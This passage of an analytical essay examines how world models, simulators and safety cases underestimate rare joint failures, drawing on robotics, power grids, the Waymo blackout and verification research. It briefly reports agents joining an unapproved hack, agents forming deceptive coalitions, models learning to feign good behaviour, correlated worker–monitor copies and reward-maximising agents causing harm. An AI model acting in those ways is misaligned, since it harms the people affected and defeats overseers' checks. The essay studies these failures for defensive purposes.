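Recombination can also help by multiplying the collisions that the detector finds. With a third ball, the method can treat two colliding balls as a unit and combine their collision with many positions of the third. *MoCoDA* later replaced the copied pieces with predictions from a learned model and let developers choose which situations to generate. It trained a robot on a task that standard methods could not solve from the same recordings. It could have generated more states in which objects touch, but the quality of those predictions would have depended on how well the model had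 learned contact.

### When interactions are common

Learned models can represent interactions well if the data contain many of them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, trained three kinds of neural network on 900 short simulated sequences. A third showed objects moving freely, a third showed collisions, and in the rest one object was temporarily hidden. Each network saw eight frames and predicted the next eight.

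In all nine training runs, the networks predicted better than a rule that assumed constant speed and direction, with errors between 30% and 73% of that rule's. A simple classifier given a network's internal state identified which of the three kinds of sequence the network was processing, with a perfect score every time. When Liu and Chen removed the part of the internal state most closely associated with contact, predictions around collisions got worse in all nine runs, by more than twice as much on average as when they removed a random part of the same size. The networks had therefore learned something about contact and were using it.

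The collision sequences averaged 1.5 frames of contact out of 30, and about one frame in 60 of the whole dataset showed contact. That is about 17 times as often as the paddle hit the ball in Breakout, and far more often than a power grid collapses. The study did not aim to measure how rare contact could become before the networks stopped learning it. A benchmark could measure this by removing collisions from the data.

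### Guarantees for factored beliefs

Some factored methods come with a mathematical limit on their error. The best-known limit applies to belief states, which give a probability for each state that a partly observed system might be in. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied a shortcut that keeps a separate belief about each component and treats the components as independent. At each step, the program works out how the system may have changed, replaces the result with a product of separate beliefs, and updates that product with new observations.

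Each replacement adds an error, but Boyen and Koller proved that the expected total stays bounded because random changes gradually erase the difference between the true and the approximate belief. They measured the error by the KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under p, where p is the true probability and q is the approximate one. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the smallest overlap between the possible futures of any two states. If each replacement adds at most ε, the expected total never exceeds ε/γ.

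Suppose a working machine has a 90% chance of working tomorrow and a broken one has a 60% chance. The two forecasts overlap by 60% on "working" and 10% on "broken", so γ is 0.7 and the total error is at most 1.4 times ε. If a working machine has a 99.9% chance and a broken one has a 1% chance because repairs take months, γ is 0.011 and the limit rises to 91 times ε.

Links between components also loosen the limit. For a system of several components, Boyen and Koller replace γ with (γ/r)^q, where γ is now the lowest value for any component. Here r is the largest number of components that can influence any one component, and q is the largest number that any one component can influence, with both counts including the component itself. With γ = 0.7 and no links, the limit is 1.4ε. If each component can influence and be influenced by two others, the limit is about 79ε. As in Keliger and Ráth's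 bound, a link counts the same however rarely it operates.

In their experiments, the shortcut was orders of magnitude faster than the exact calculation and only slightly less accurate. However, a small KL divergence does not rule out a large error in the probability of a rare joint failure. Boyen and Koller later showed that splitting a belief into two independent parts adds an error equal to the mutual information between them. In the two-component example, this error is 0.00036 nats, yet assuming independence makes the estimated probability of joint failure 83 times too low. In general, a program with a total error of 0.001 nats can give an event with a true probability of one in 10,000 a probability 60,000 times lower.

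Their 1999 method treats two components jointly after a strong interaction, until the correlation between them has faded. Both versions limit the error from simplifying beliefs about a known system, but they assume that the rules for how the system changes are correct, so they don't protect against a coupling missing from those rules.

Poupart and Boutilier's *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* proposed measuring such errors by how much they reduce the value of the resulting decisions instead of by KL divergence.

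### Simulating one region and predicting the rest

Influence-based abstraction uses this kind of measure. It simulates one region of a large system in detail and replaces the rest with a prediction of how it affects that region. For example, a simulator of the traffic lights at one junction needs only a prediction of when cars will arrive from the rest of the city.

In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) tried this on a simulated grid of 25 junctions. They recorded traffic in the full simulator and trained a neural network to predict arrivals at one junction. They then trained an AI system to control the lights there, using only the local simulator and the neural network. The system performed as well as one trained in the full simulator and took about a third of the time to train. The method also worked for a robot collecting items in a warehouse with 36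 others.

Suau and colleagues describe a modular simulator in which a learned model supplies one of the signals. They warn that some influences may occur only after very specific sequences of actions, so recordings of random actions may not contain them. Their solution is to periodically return to the full simulator and retrain the model on the AI system's new behaviour. This requires a full simulator that contains the influence.

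Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, had calculated how much an inaccurate prediction can cost. If an AI system plans with the approximate influence, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible plan is at most

2 h² |R| × (largest influence error),

where h is the number of steps and |R| is the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step. To find the influence error for a given history of the region, one adds up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each outcome. The limit uses the history with the largest error.

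Suppose h is 100 and each step earns between −1 and 1. If the largest influence error is 0.01, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 200. The total reward ranges from −100 to 100, so no plan could lose more than 200 anyway, and the guarantee adds no information.

A catastrophic outcome makes the accuracy requirement much stricter. If one outcome has a penalty of a million, |R| is a million, and guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires an influence error below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A predictor would be too inaccurate if it gave zero probability to an event that happens once in 30 billion steps. No realistic amount of recorded data could show that a predictor meets this standard.

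Training also aims to reduce the average error rather than the largest one. Congeduti and colleagues argue that in many problems a low average error also means a low maximum error, and they found that lower average errors went with better decisions in three small simulated tasks. A rare strong coupling is an exception. Suppose a predictor is perfect for all but one of a million equally likely histories, and completely wrong for that one. Its average error is 0.000002. If that mistake leads the AI system into the outcome that loses a million, the expected loss is 1 per step, as much as the system can gain on an ordinary step.

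Congeduti and colleagues consider the limit too cautious in many cases because it assumes the worst mistake at every step. They suggest replacing the maximum with an average. An average would give more useful guarantees for ordinary tasks, but for catastrophes it would have to weight each error by the harm it could do, which again requires knowing which situations could lead to catastrophe.

### Would an unfactored model do better?

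An unfactored model predicts the whole next state from the whole current state. It has no lists of dependencies that could omit a link, so it can in principle represent any coupling. But it gets no more training examples of rare interactions than a factored model does, and it may learn less from each.

Suppose that, among ten objects, some pair interacts about once every 1,000 steps. A million-step recording would contain about 1,000 interactions, an average of 22 for each of the 45 pairs. A factored model that uses the same rule for every pair can learn that rule from all 1,000, while an unfactored model may have to learn each pair's behaviour from about 22. But if the real rules differ between pairs, using one rule for all of them could hide a pair that behaves unusually.

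The two designs also tend to make different mistakes. A factored model with no link between two objects treats them as independent, which usually makes joint failures too rare. Thakkar and colleagues found that their unfactored model moved boxes by 5 to 10 centimetres when nothing had touched them. Such errors add couplings that don't exist, which could make joint failures look either too common or too rare. Large unfactored networks, including the video models that some developers use to evaluate robots, may have learned about an interaction from other data, but if it is rare everywhere, they too will have few examples to learn from.

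A factored model is easier to check by hand. An engineer who knows that gas wells need electricity can look for that link in the model's lists and add it if it is missing, even if the recordings contain no blackout. An unfactored network has no list to read, so the engineer would have to simulate a blackout and see whether the gas keeps flowing.

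## Where models used to vet AI systems leave couplings out

Developers can vet an AI system by proving it safe in a world model, running it in a learned simulator, or testing it alone before releasing many copies. Each of these checks can miss a dangerous coupling.

### Proofs that hold inside a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which of the AI system's effects are acceptable. For a system that runs a power grid, it might be that no hospital loses power for more than an hour. The verifier is a program that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

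The proof applies only to the modeled world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate harm rather than underestimate it. A missing coupling breaks this requirement. If the model has no link from the grid to the gas wells, the verifier can correctly prove that a plan keeps the hospitals supplied in the model, but the real hospitals may still lose power when the wells stop.

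Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But ε is hard to determine. If an engineer compared the model with ten years of daily records and found no discrepancy, they could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at most about 0.0008 per day. Over a year, that guarantees only a 74% probability of safety. Even this figure assumes that the AI system doesn't make the switching condition more common, which it might do by running the grid in a new way.

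Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model. Andrew Dickson, for instance, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even software has this problem. An engineer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but would need a model of someone else's database, including its unknown bugs, to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger one of them.

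Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, rather than verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated harmful plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so a sufficiently accurate model should be possible. But that argument covers only deliberate harm. The funds that sold shares in August 2007 hurt one another without planning to, and an AI system could likewise set off a joint failure that neither it nor anyone else had predicted.

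### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million moved to mathematical tools instead. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely.

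The first applications are in cybersecurity. Software suits proofs better than a power grid does, because engineers can often know exactly how two programs interact. But the thesis lists grid dispatch, supply chains and medical devices as possible later applications, where missing couplings are more likely.

One aim is a common mathematical language for combining small models into larger ones, even if one uses differential equations and another uses probabilities. Engineers could then prove something about each part and combine the results. For example, a gas company might prove that its network delivers enough fuel as long as the wells have electricity, and a grid operator might prove that its grid supplies enough electricity as long as the power stations have fuel. Each proof relies on the other's conclusion. A sound rule for combining proofs would expose this loop, but only if the gas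 company had written down its assumption about electricity, which it might not think to do if its wells had never lost power.

Ammann acknowledges that as proofs get larger, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to audit both. The programme also plans to represent uncertainty that a single probability can't express, and to monitor systems while they run.

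### A simulator that learned from video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Veo 2, a video-generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see as the robot moves. The resulting simulator is unfactored, so it has no list of links to audit, and whether it represents a coupling depends on what it has learned.

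The team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the robots' control policy and five tasks. In 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also tested five policies in less familiar scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86.

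The simulator also ranked the changes well by difficulty, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. This means that the largest real difference in success rate between a condition and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it was, on average, six percentage points.

The simulator also produced some dangerous behaviour. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, so the simulator can represent at least some of the couplings that matter for safety.

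The model is weakest at simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because robots do much of their physical harm through contact. The team expects more varied training data to help.

Each simulated run lasts only eight seconds, which leaves out delayed effects. The team mentions leaving plastic on a stove as something a robot should avoid. An eight-second video might show the robot putting the plastic down neatly and end long before someone turns on the stove.

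Good rankings are also weak evidence about rare harm. A policy that completed all 80 familiar tests without an accident could still have a true accident rate as high as 3.7% (with 95% confidence). The simulator tends to predict too little success, but it can still underestimate danger, because a simulated gripper that fails to pick up a knife cannot then drop it on someone.

Wang and colleagues point out that the value of such a test also depends on how independent the simulator is of the system it evaluates, because shared data and internal representations can make both fail together. In DeepMind's tests, the policies were Gemini Robotics models, and another Gemini model filtered the safety scenarios. A hazard that Gemini models tend to fail to detect could therefore be missing from the tests for the same reason that the robot does not respond to it. The team recommends combining large-scale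 simulation with careful small-scale tests on real robots, which would catch some of these errors.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the more general objection that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety, because models often leave out the causal links and operating assumptions behind a safety claim. For instance, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog without representing what would happen if fog disabled a particular sensor.

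### Testing one agent at a time

A developer may test a single AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, and then run thousands of copies. The test measures the marginal probability that one copy fails. It doesn't measure how often copies fail together or how they affect one another.

Several recent works argue that testing AI systems separately can miss failures that arise when they are used together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people can get around models' safeguards by combining models that evaluators had judged safe separately, and that this can also happen by accident. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent benchmarks, concludes that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested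 alone may form them in certain communication networks.

In a serious incident in 2026, hundreds of agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that no operator had approved the harmful activity and that few of the agents refused to take part.

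Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded on the answers to 50 questions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The copies tended to be all right or all wrong. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then N copies are worth about

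N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With a ρ of 0.68, ten copies are worth 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because even a million copies would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

Models from different companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the errors of ideal forecasters would be somewhat correlated too. If two of them correctly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much always depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

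Tieman and Markou studied 38 models on ten sets of benchmark questions. To allow for wrong answers that match by chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers would do so. They also measured how differently two models write by how well a compression program shrinks their texts together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, but the association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22). When five models voted, groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

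A developer can therefore reduce shared errors by mixing models, but this method reduces them only slightly. These experiments used forecasts and exam questions, and Tieman and Markou left tool-using agents for future work. It is still uncertain how often models that share wrong answers would also take the same dangerous actions.

### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis provide real-world evidence of how copies of an AI system can fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a human employee, and waits for confirmation that it can proceed.

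Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests for help rose far above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers rather than the dark lights, so the total does not measure how much the cars added to the congestion.

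The cars did cause some harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

The blackout was a common cause, but couplings between the cars made its effects worse. All the cars relied on the same limited staff of assistants, so each car's request for help could lengthen the wait for the others. This coupling is close to zero on a normal day, when assistants are free. Cars also blocked one another in the street. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

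Waymo had little warning from experience. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that the confirmation requests, which dated from its early deployment, had worked well in smaller outages.

### How a help desk gets overwhelmed

A small outage can be a poor test for a large one. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars and 70 assistants on duty, roughly the figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The example's other numbers are invented because the real request rates are not public. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

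Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help about once an hour, so the fleet sends about 50 requests a minute and keeps 25 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 70 are busy at a given moment is less than one in a trillion.

Now suppose that part of a city loses power, and each car there needs help again two minutes after its last answer.

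| Cars in the blackout | Average time to get an answer | Cars in the blackout standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 seconds | 30 |
| 400 | 2.1 minutes | about 200 |
| 800 | 5.5 minutes | about 590 |

The staff can keep up until about 240 cars are in the blackout. Beyond that, each extra car lengthens the wait for all the others, including cars in other cities that share the same staff. A simulation that ran one car at a time with a fixed 30-second wait would be right on every normal day and in the outage with 150 cars, but badly wrong in the outage with 800.

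The real system differs in important ways. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, and that it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, expected trips and mileage. Such forecasts work well when requests are independent, but they would account for a blackout only if someone had included one.

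Public documents do not show whether Waymo's engineers had simulated a large blackout, or whether their simulations limited the number of available assistants. The stoppages prove that the coupling existed, but not that a simulator had missed it.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both changes deal with one switching condition, a power outage. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of charge and needed towing. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis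 get stuck*).

A fleet can block a city's streets even when its cars are individually very safe. In its letter to the senator, Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

### Why searching for the best plan makes the error worse

In the cases so far, the missing coupling caused harm only when the switching condition arose by chance. An AI system that uses the model to choose its actions may cause that condition itself, because a plan looks better when the model leaves out the plan's harmful effects. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

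Suppose an AI system plans emergency power cuts using a grid model that has no link to the gas wells. The model counts the electricity saved by cutting power to the wells but no harm from the lost gas. Suppose 1% of possible plans cut power to the wells and, because of this omission, score two standard deviations higher on average than the other plans, whose scores follow a normal distribution.

| How the system chooses a plan | Chance that it cuts off the wells |
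|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 32% |
| Best of 1,000 | 67% |
| Best of a million | 99% |

The system can choose a bad plan just by searching well, without intending harm or knowing that the model is wrong. A more capable system that compares more plans is more likely to choose a bad one. A verifier would not help, since the chosen plan meets the specification in the model. An engineer who checked randomly chosen plans against reality would find that 99% of them did not affect the wells.

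The effect depends on the harmful plans having an advantage in the model. If cutting off the wells saved nothing, the chance of choosing a harmful plan would stay at 1% however many plans the system compared. But the harms a model leaves out often come with benefits it includes. Sharing one maintenance crew between two factories is cheaper than hiring two, but one crew can't repair both factories at once. A model in which the factories never break down at the same time would include the savings and leave out this drawback.

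Dalrymple and colleagues' partial answer is to use safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. In the example, if the system picked at random among the plans that scored above the average of the ordinary plans, the chance of cutting off the wells would be about 2%. But a company would probably want the cheapest of those plans, and searching for it would bring the problem back.

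The limits on lost reward from the previous section hold for the best-scoring plan, but nobody can calculate them for a coupling they don't know about.

### Do layers of protection fail together?

AI developers often rely on several safeguards at once, in the hope that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this approach depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still one in ten.

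Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of adding safeguards. Suppose each of ten safeguards has an overall failure rate of 10%, and there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten. If they otherwise fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is about 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if they were fully independent. Using ten safeguards instead of one then reduces the risk only tenfold.

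Dung and Mai checked seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions in which such methods might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train language models. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The second has an AI system do the rating, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. In one of those five, a model learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved.

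Other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour such as dishonesty. According to Dung and Mai, these methods clearly share only one of the seven weaknesses: both could fail if a model carries over what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

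These judgements rest on argument, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail under different conditions. A company that uses copies of the same model as both worker and monitor would probably get less protection than it would from two independent safeguards, because the copies' errors are strongly correlated.

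### Multiplying confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. They treated the parts as independent, multiplied the probabilities, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

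Independence is a fairly safe assumption here. When all seven parts must be true, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, however those chances depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues also added the chances this way and got nearly the same answer. If the parts tend to be false together, the true confidence is higher than the product.

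A safety case risks missing a coupling when it offers several arguments for the same claim, any one of which would be enough. Barrett and colleagues suggest that using diverse arguments in this way might make high confidence easier to reach. Two arguments that are each 90% likely to be sound give 99% confidence if they are independent. If both rest on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, confidence drops to about 95%.

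Barrett and colleagues state their assumption of independence and warn that other structures could give different results. Dalrymple and colleagues also state this assumption when they say that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of 1/n, have a combined rate of 1/n² if their failures are independent. They give a self-driving car's cameras and radar as a possible example. Neither work shows that AI companies multiply failure probabilities carelessly in their own safety cases. But a reviewer should check what the supposedly separate arguments in a safety case have in common. If two of them rely on the same world model, a coupling missing from that model could defeat both.

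## How to test whether a simulator underestimates joint failures

Rerunning a simulator will not reveal a coupling it lacks. A reviewer needs something to compare it with, such as historical records, a second version of the simulator, an artificial world with known rules or the real components. The usual measure in such a comparison is the underestimation ratio introduced earlier,

U = true or observed frequency of a joint failure / probability the simulator gives it.

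A U of 1 means the simulator is right, and a U below 1 means it overstates the risk.

Joint failures are so rare that estimates of U are often very uncertain. In the earlier two-component example, the independent model predicts 0.012 joint failures in 10,000 days. If one occurs, the estimate of U is 83, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 460. That interval is too wide to show how wrong the model is, but the failure is still fairly good evidence that the model is wrong, because the model gives only a 1.2% chance of any joint failure in that time. If none occurs, the estimate is zero, but the true value of U could still be as high as 250.

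### Hindcasting

Hindcasting means using a simulator to predict events that have already happened, giving it only what people knew beforehand. A fair hindcast has four steps:

1. Choose the systems, the years and the definition of a joint failure before looking at what happened.
2. For each year, use the version of the simulator and the data that existed when the year began.
3. Add up the predicted number of joint failures over all the systems and years, including the quiet ones.
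4. Divide the number that occurred by the number predicted.

Studying only famous disasters would make even a perfect simulator look bad. Suppose 200 grids each have a 1% chance of a joint failure every year, and the simulator predicts exactly that. Over five years, about ten failures will occur and the simulator predicts ten, so U is about 1. If a researcher looks only at the ten cases in which a grid failed, the predictions for those cases total 0.1 and U appears to be 100.

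A hindcast needs many records to detect an underestimate. Suppose a simulator predicts one joint failure per 100 years for each grid, and the true rate is three. With 100 grid-years of records, a standard statistical test has only about a 35% chance of detecting the error. With 300 grid-years, the chance is about 80%. The test would need more records if the grids shared weather, because their failures would not be independent.

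The records may also be incomplete. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied failures between cloud computing systems. They note that cloud companies typically report only their most severe incidents, and that people are more likely to report a failure that causes a crash than a silent one. If joint failures are missing from the records, U will be too low.

Old versions of the simulator may no longer exist, and an engineer who rebuilds one may unconsciously include lessons from the disaster. A world model trained on recent data may also reflect the disaster. Some studies come close to a hindcast without meeting all these conditions. For example, Murphy and colleagues compared real generator outages with simulated outages that occurred independently of each other, but they took the simulation's failure rates from the same years as the real outages.

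Like the outage records that PJM relies on, a hindcast can't reveal a coupling that has never operated.

### Running the same components coupled and uncoupled

An engineer can measure how much a coupling matters by running the simulator with and without it. In the uncoupled runs, the engineer fixes the signal between the two components at its everyday value, such as a steady supply of electricity to the gas wells. Both sets of runs use the same random inputs, such as the weather and equipment faults, so any difference in the results comes from the coupling.

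This test can distinguish a coupling from a common cause, which counting joint failures cannot do. Suppose the switching condition in the two-component example makes A fail, and A's failure then makes B fail. Both fail on 101 days in a million with the link and 1.1 days in a million without it, so a simulator that left out the link would have a U of about 92. This is higher than 83 because removing the link also makes B more reliable. If the condition instead makes both components fail directly, both still fail on 101 days in a million with or without the link.

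The test requires a realistic model of the coupling, as did the comparisons of simple and fuller financial models described earlier, but it can be run without records of past disasters.

If the switching condition is rare, most pairs of runs will be identical. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that could help. It runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely events that make one fail but not the other. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with the one it was replacing. The same search could compare a coupled simulator with an uncoupled copy.

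Software engineers can run such comparisons on the real system. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) looks for failures that keep themselves going, like one that disrupted Amazon's cloud services on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a management program moved too many small blocks of data to a few servers. Those servers' status reports became so large that they arrived late, so the program treated the servers as broken and moved their data to other servers, which then had the same problem.

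CSnake runs an existing test of the software twice, once normally and once with a deliberate fault, such as a delay. It attributes any additional fault in the second run to the one it introduced. It then joins these links across tests. If fault A causes fault B in one test and B causes A in another, it reports a possible loop, so no single test has to meet all the conditions for the whole failure. CSnake found 15 such problems in five widely used systems, and developers had confirmed five of the problems.

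Because CSnake runs the real software, it can find links that nobody thought to model, but only if each link appears in at least one existing test. It checks only approximately whether the conditions for two links can occur together, so some of the loops it reports may be impossible.

### A benchmark with a planted coupling

Nobody knows the true probability of a real disaster, but researchers can set it themselves in an artificial world. A benchmark based on such a world could show whether learned models miss a rare coupling because they are factored, because they have too little data, or for another reason. One possible design has the following rules:

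- There are ten components, and each has a 1% chance of failing by itself on any day. Repairs take two days.
- An operator runs the system at full or reduced output.
- A switching condition is present on 1 day in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the version of the world.
- If a component fails while the condition is present and the system is at full output, the other nine fail the next day. Otherwise failures do not spread.

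Researchers would also vary how visible the condition is. In one version, the data include a label for whether it is present. In another, the data include two gauge readings, and the condition is present only when both are unusually high. In the hardest version, the data contain no sign of it.

Three kinds of model then learn from the same records. The factored model uses a fixed list of what each component depends on, and the locally factored model uses lists that change with the state. The unfactored model gives a single joint probability for the next state of all ten components. A neural network that predicts a separate probability for each component, as many do, does not count as unfactored here, even if every prediction uses the whole current state.

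The small record has 100,000 days at each output level, and the large one has 10 million. Researchers would repeat each setting with, say, 20 different records, because the number of joint failures in a record varies by chance. In the setting where joint failures are rarest, a small record has a 38% chance of containing none.

As well as measuring U, the benchmark would use each model to vet two policies, one that always runs at full output and one at reduced output. A policy passes if the model's estimate of the chance that all ten components fail together is below 0.1% a year. The full-output policy is unsafe at all three levels of rarity.

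| Condition present | Joint failures at full output, small record | Joint failures at full output, large record | True yearly risk at full output | U above which the unsafe policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 96 | 9,560 | 29% | 350 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 10 | 956 | 3.4% | 35 |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1 | 96 | 0.35% | 3.5 |

A model that always predicted disaster would never pass the unsafe policy, so the benchmark also needs a world with no coupling. The components fail just as often in that world, but their failures never spread. The full-output policy is safe there, so any model that rejects it has raised a false alarm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests measuring how often world models lead a system to accept an unsafe action and how often they make it hold back unnecessarily.

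The pattern of results would point to a cause:

| Result in the world with a coupling | What it would blame |
|---|---|
| On the large record, U stays high for the factored models and falls to about 1 for the unfactored one | Factoring |
| U is high for all three on the small record and about 1 on the large one | Scarce data |
| U stays high for all three on the large record | Neither; perhaps the training method or the size of the models |
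| U is about 1 for all three on both records | Neither; these models do not have the problem at this rarity |

If only the model with fixed lists fails, the fixed lists caused the failure, rather than factoring in general. Researchers could also give the factored models the correct lists. If U then falls to 1, the learning algorithm had dropped the link, as the BIC did in the earlier example.

When the data contain no sign of the condition, factored models should underestimate joint failures however much data they have. Suppose the condition is present on 1 day in 1,000. After one component fails at full output, the chance that the other nine fail the next day is also 1 in 1,000. A factored model can learn that each of the nine fails about 1.1% of the time in this situation. But it multiplies these probabilities, so it puts the chance that all nine fail at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. To correct this,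 its designers would have to add a hidden variable that affects all ten components. An unfactored model could learn the right frequency, although it could not predict which days are dangerous.

No published benchmark seems to do all this, though one may exist in another field. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark for AI agents, called SafeTask. It has 1,295 tasks with harmless instructions, such as cleaning up files, and a small chance that a hidden hazard makes the quickest method disastrous. The agent can avoid the harm by checking first, which takes a little extra effort. When a hazard was present, training one model to maximise its average reward raised its rate of harm from 91.6% to 99.7%. A training method that gives more weight to the worst outcomes lowered the rate to 66.5%. SafeTask measures how agents behave, but not whether a world model assigns the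 hazard the right probability. Its hazards are also fairly common, with a median probability of 8%.

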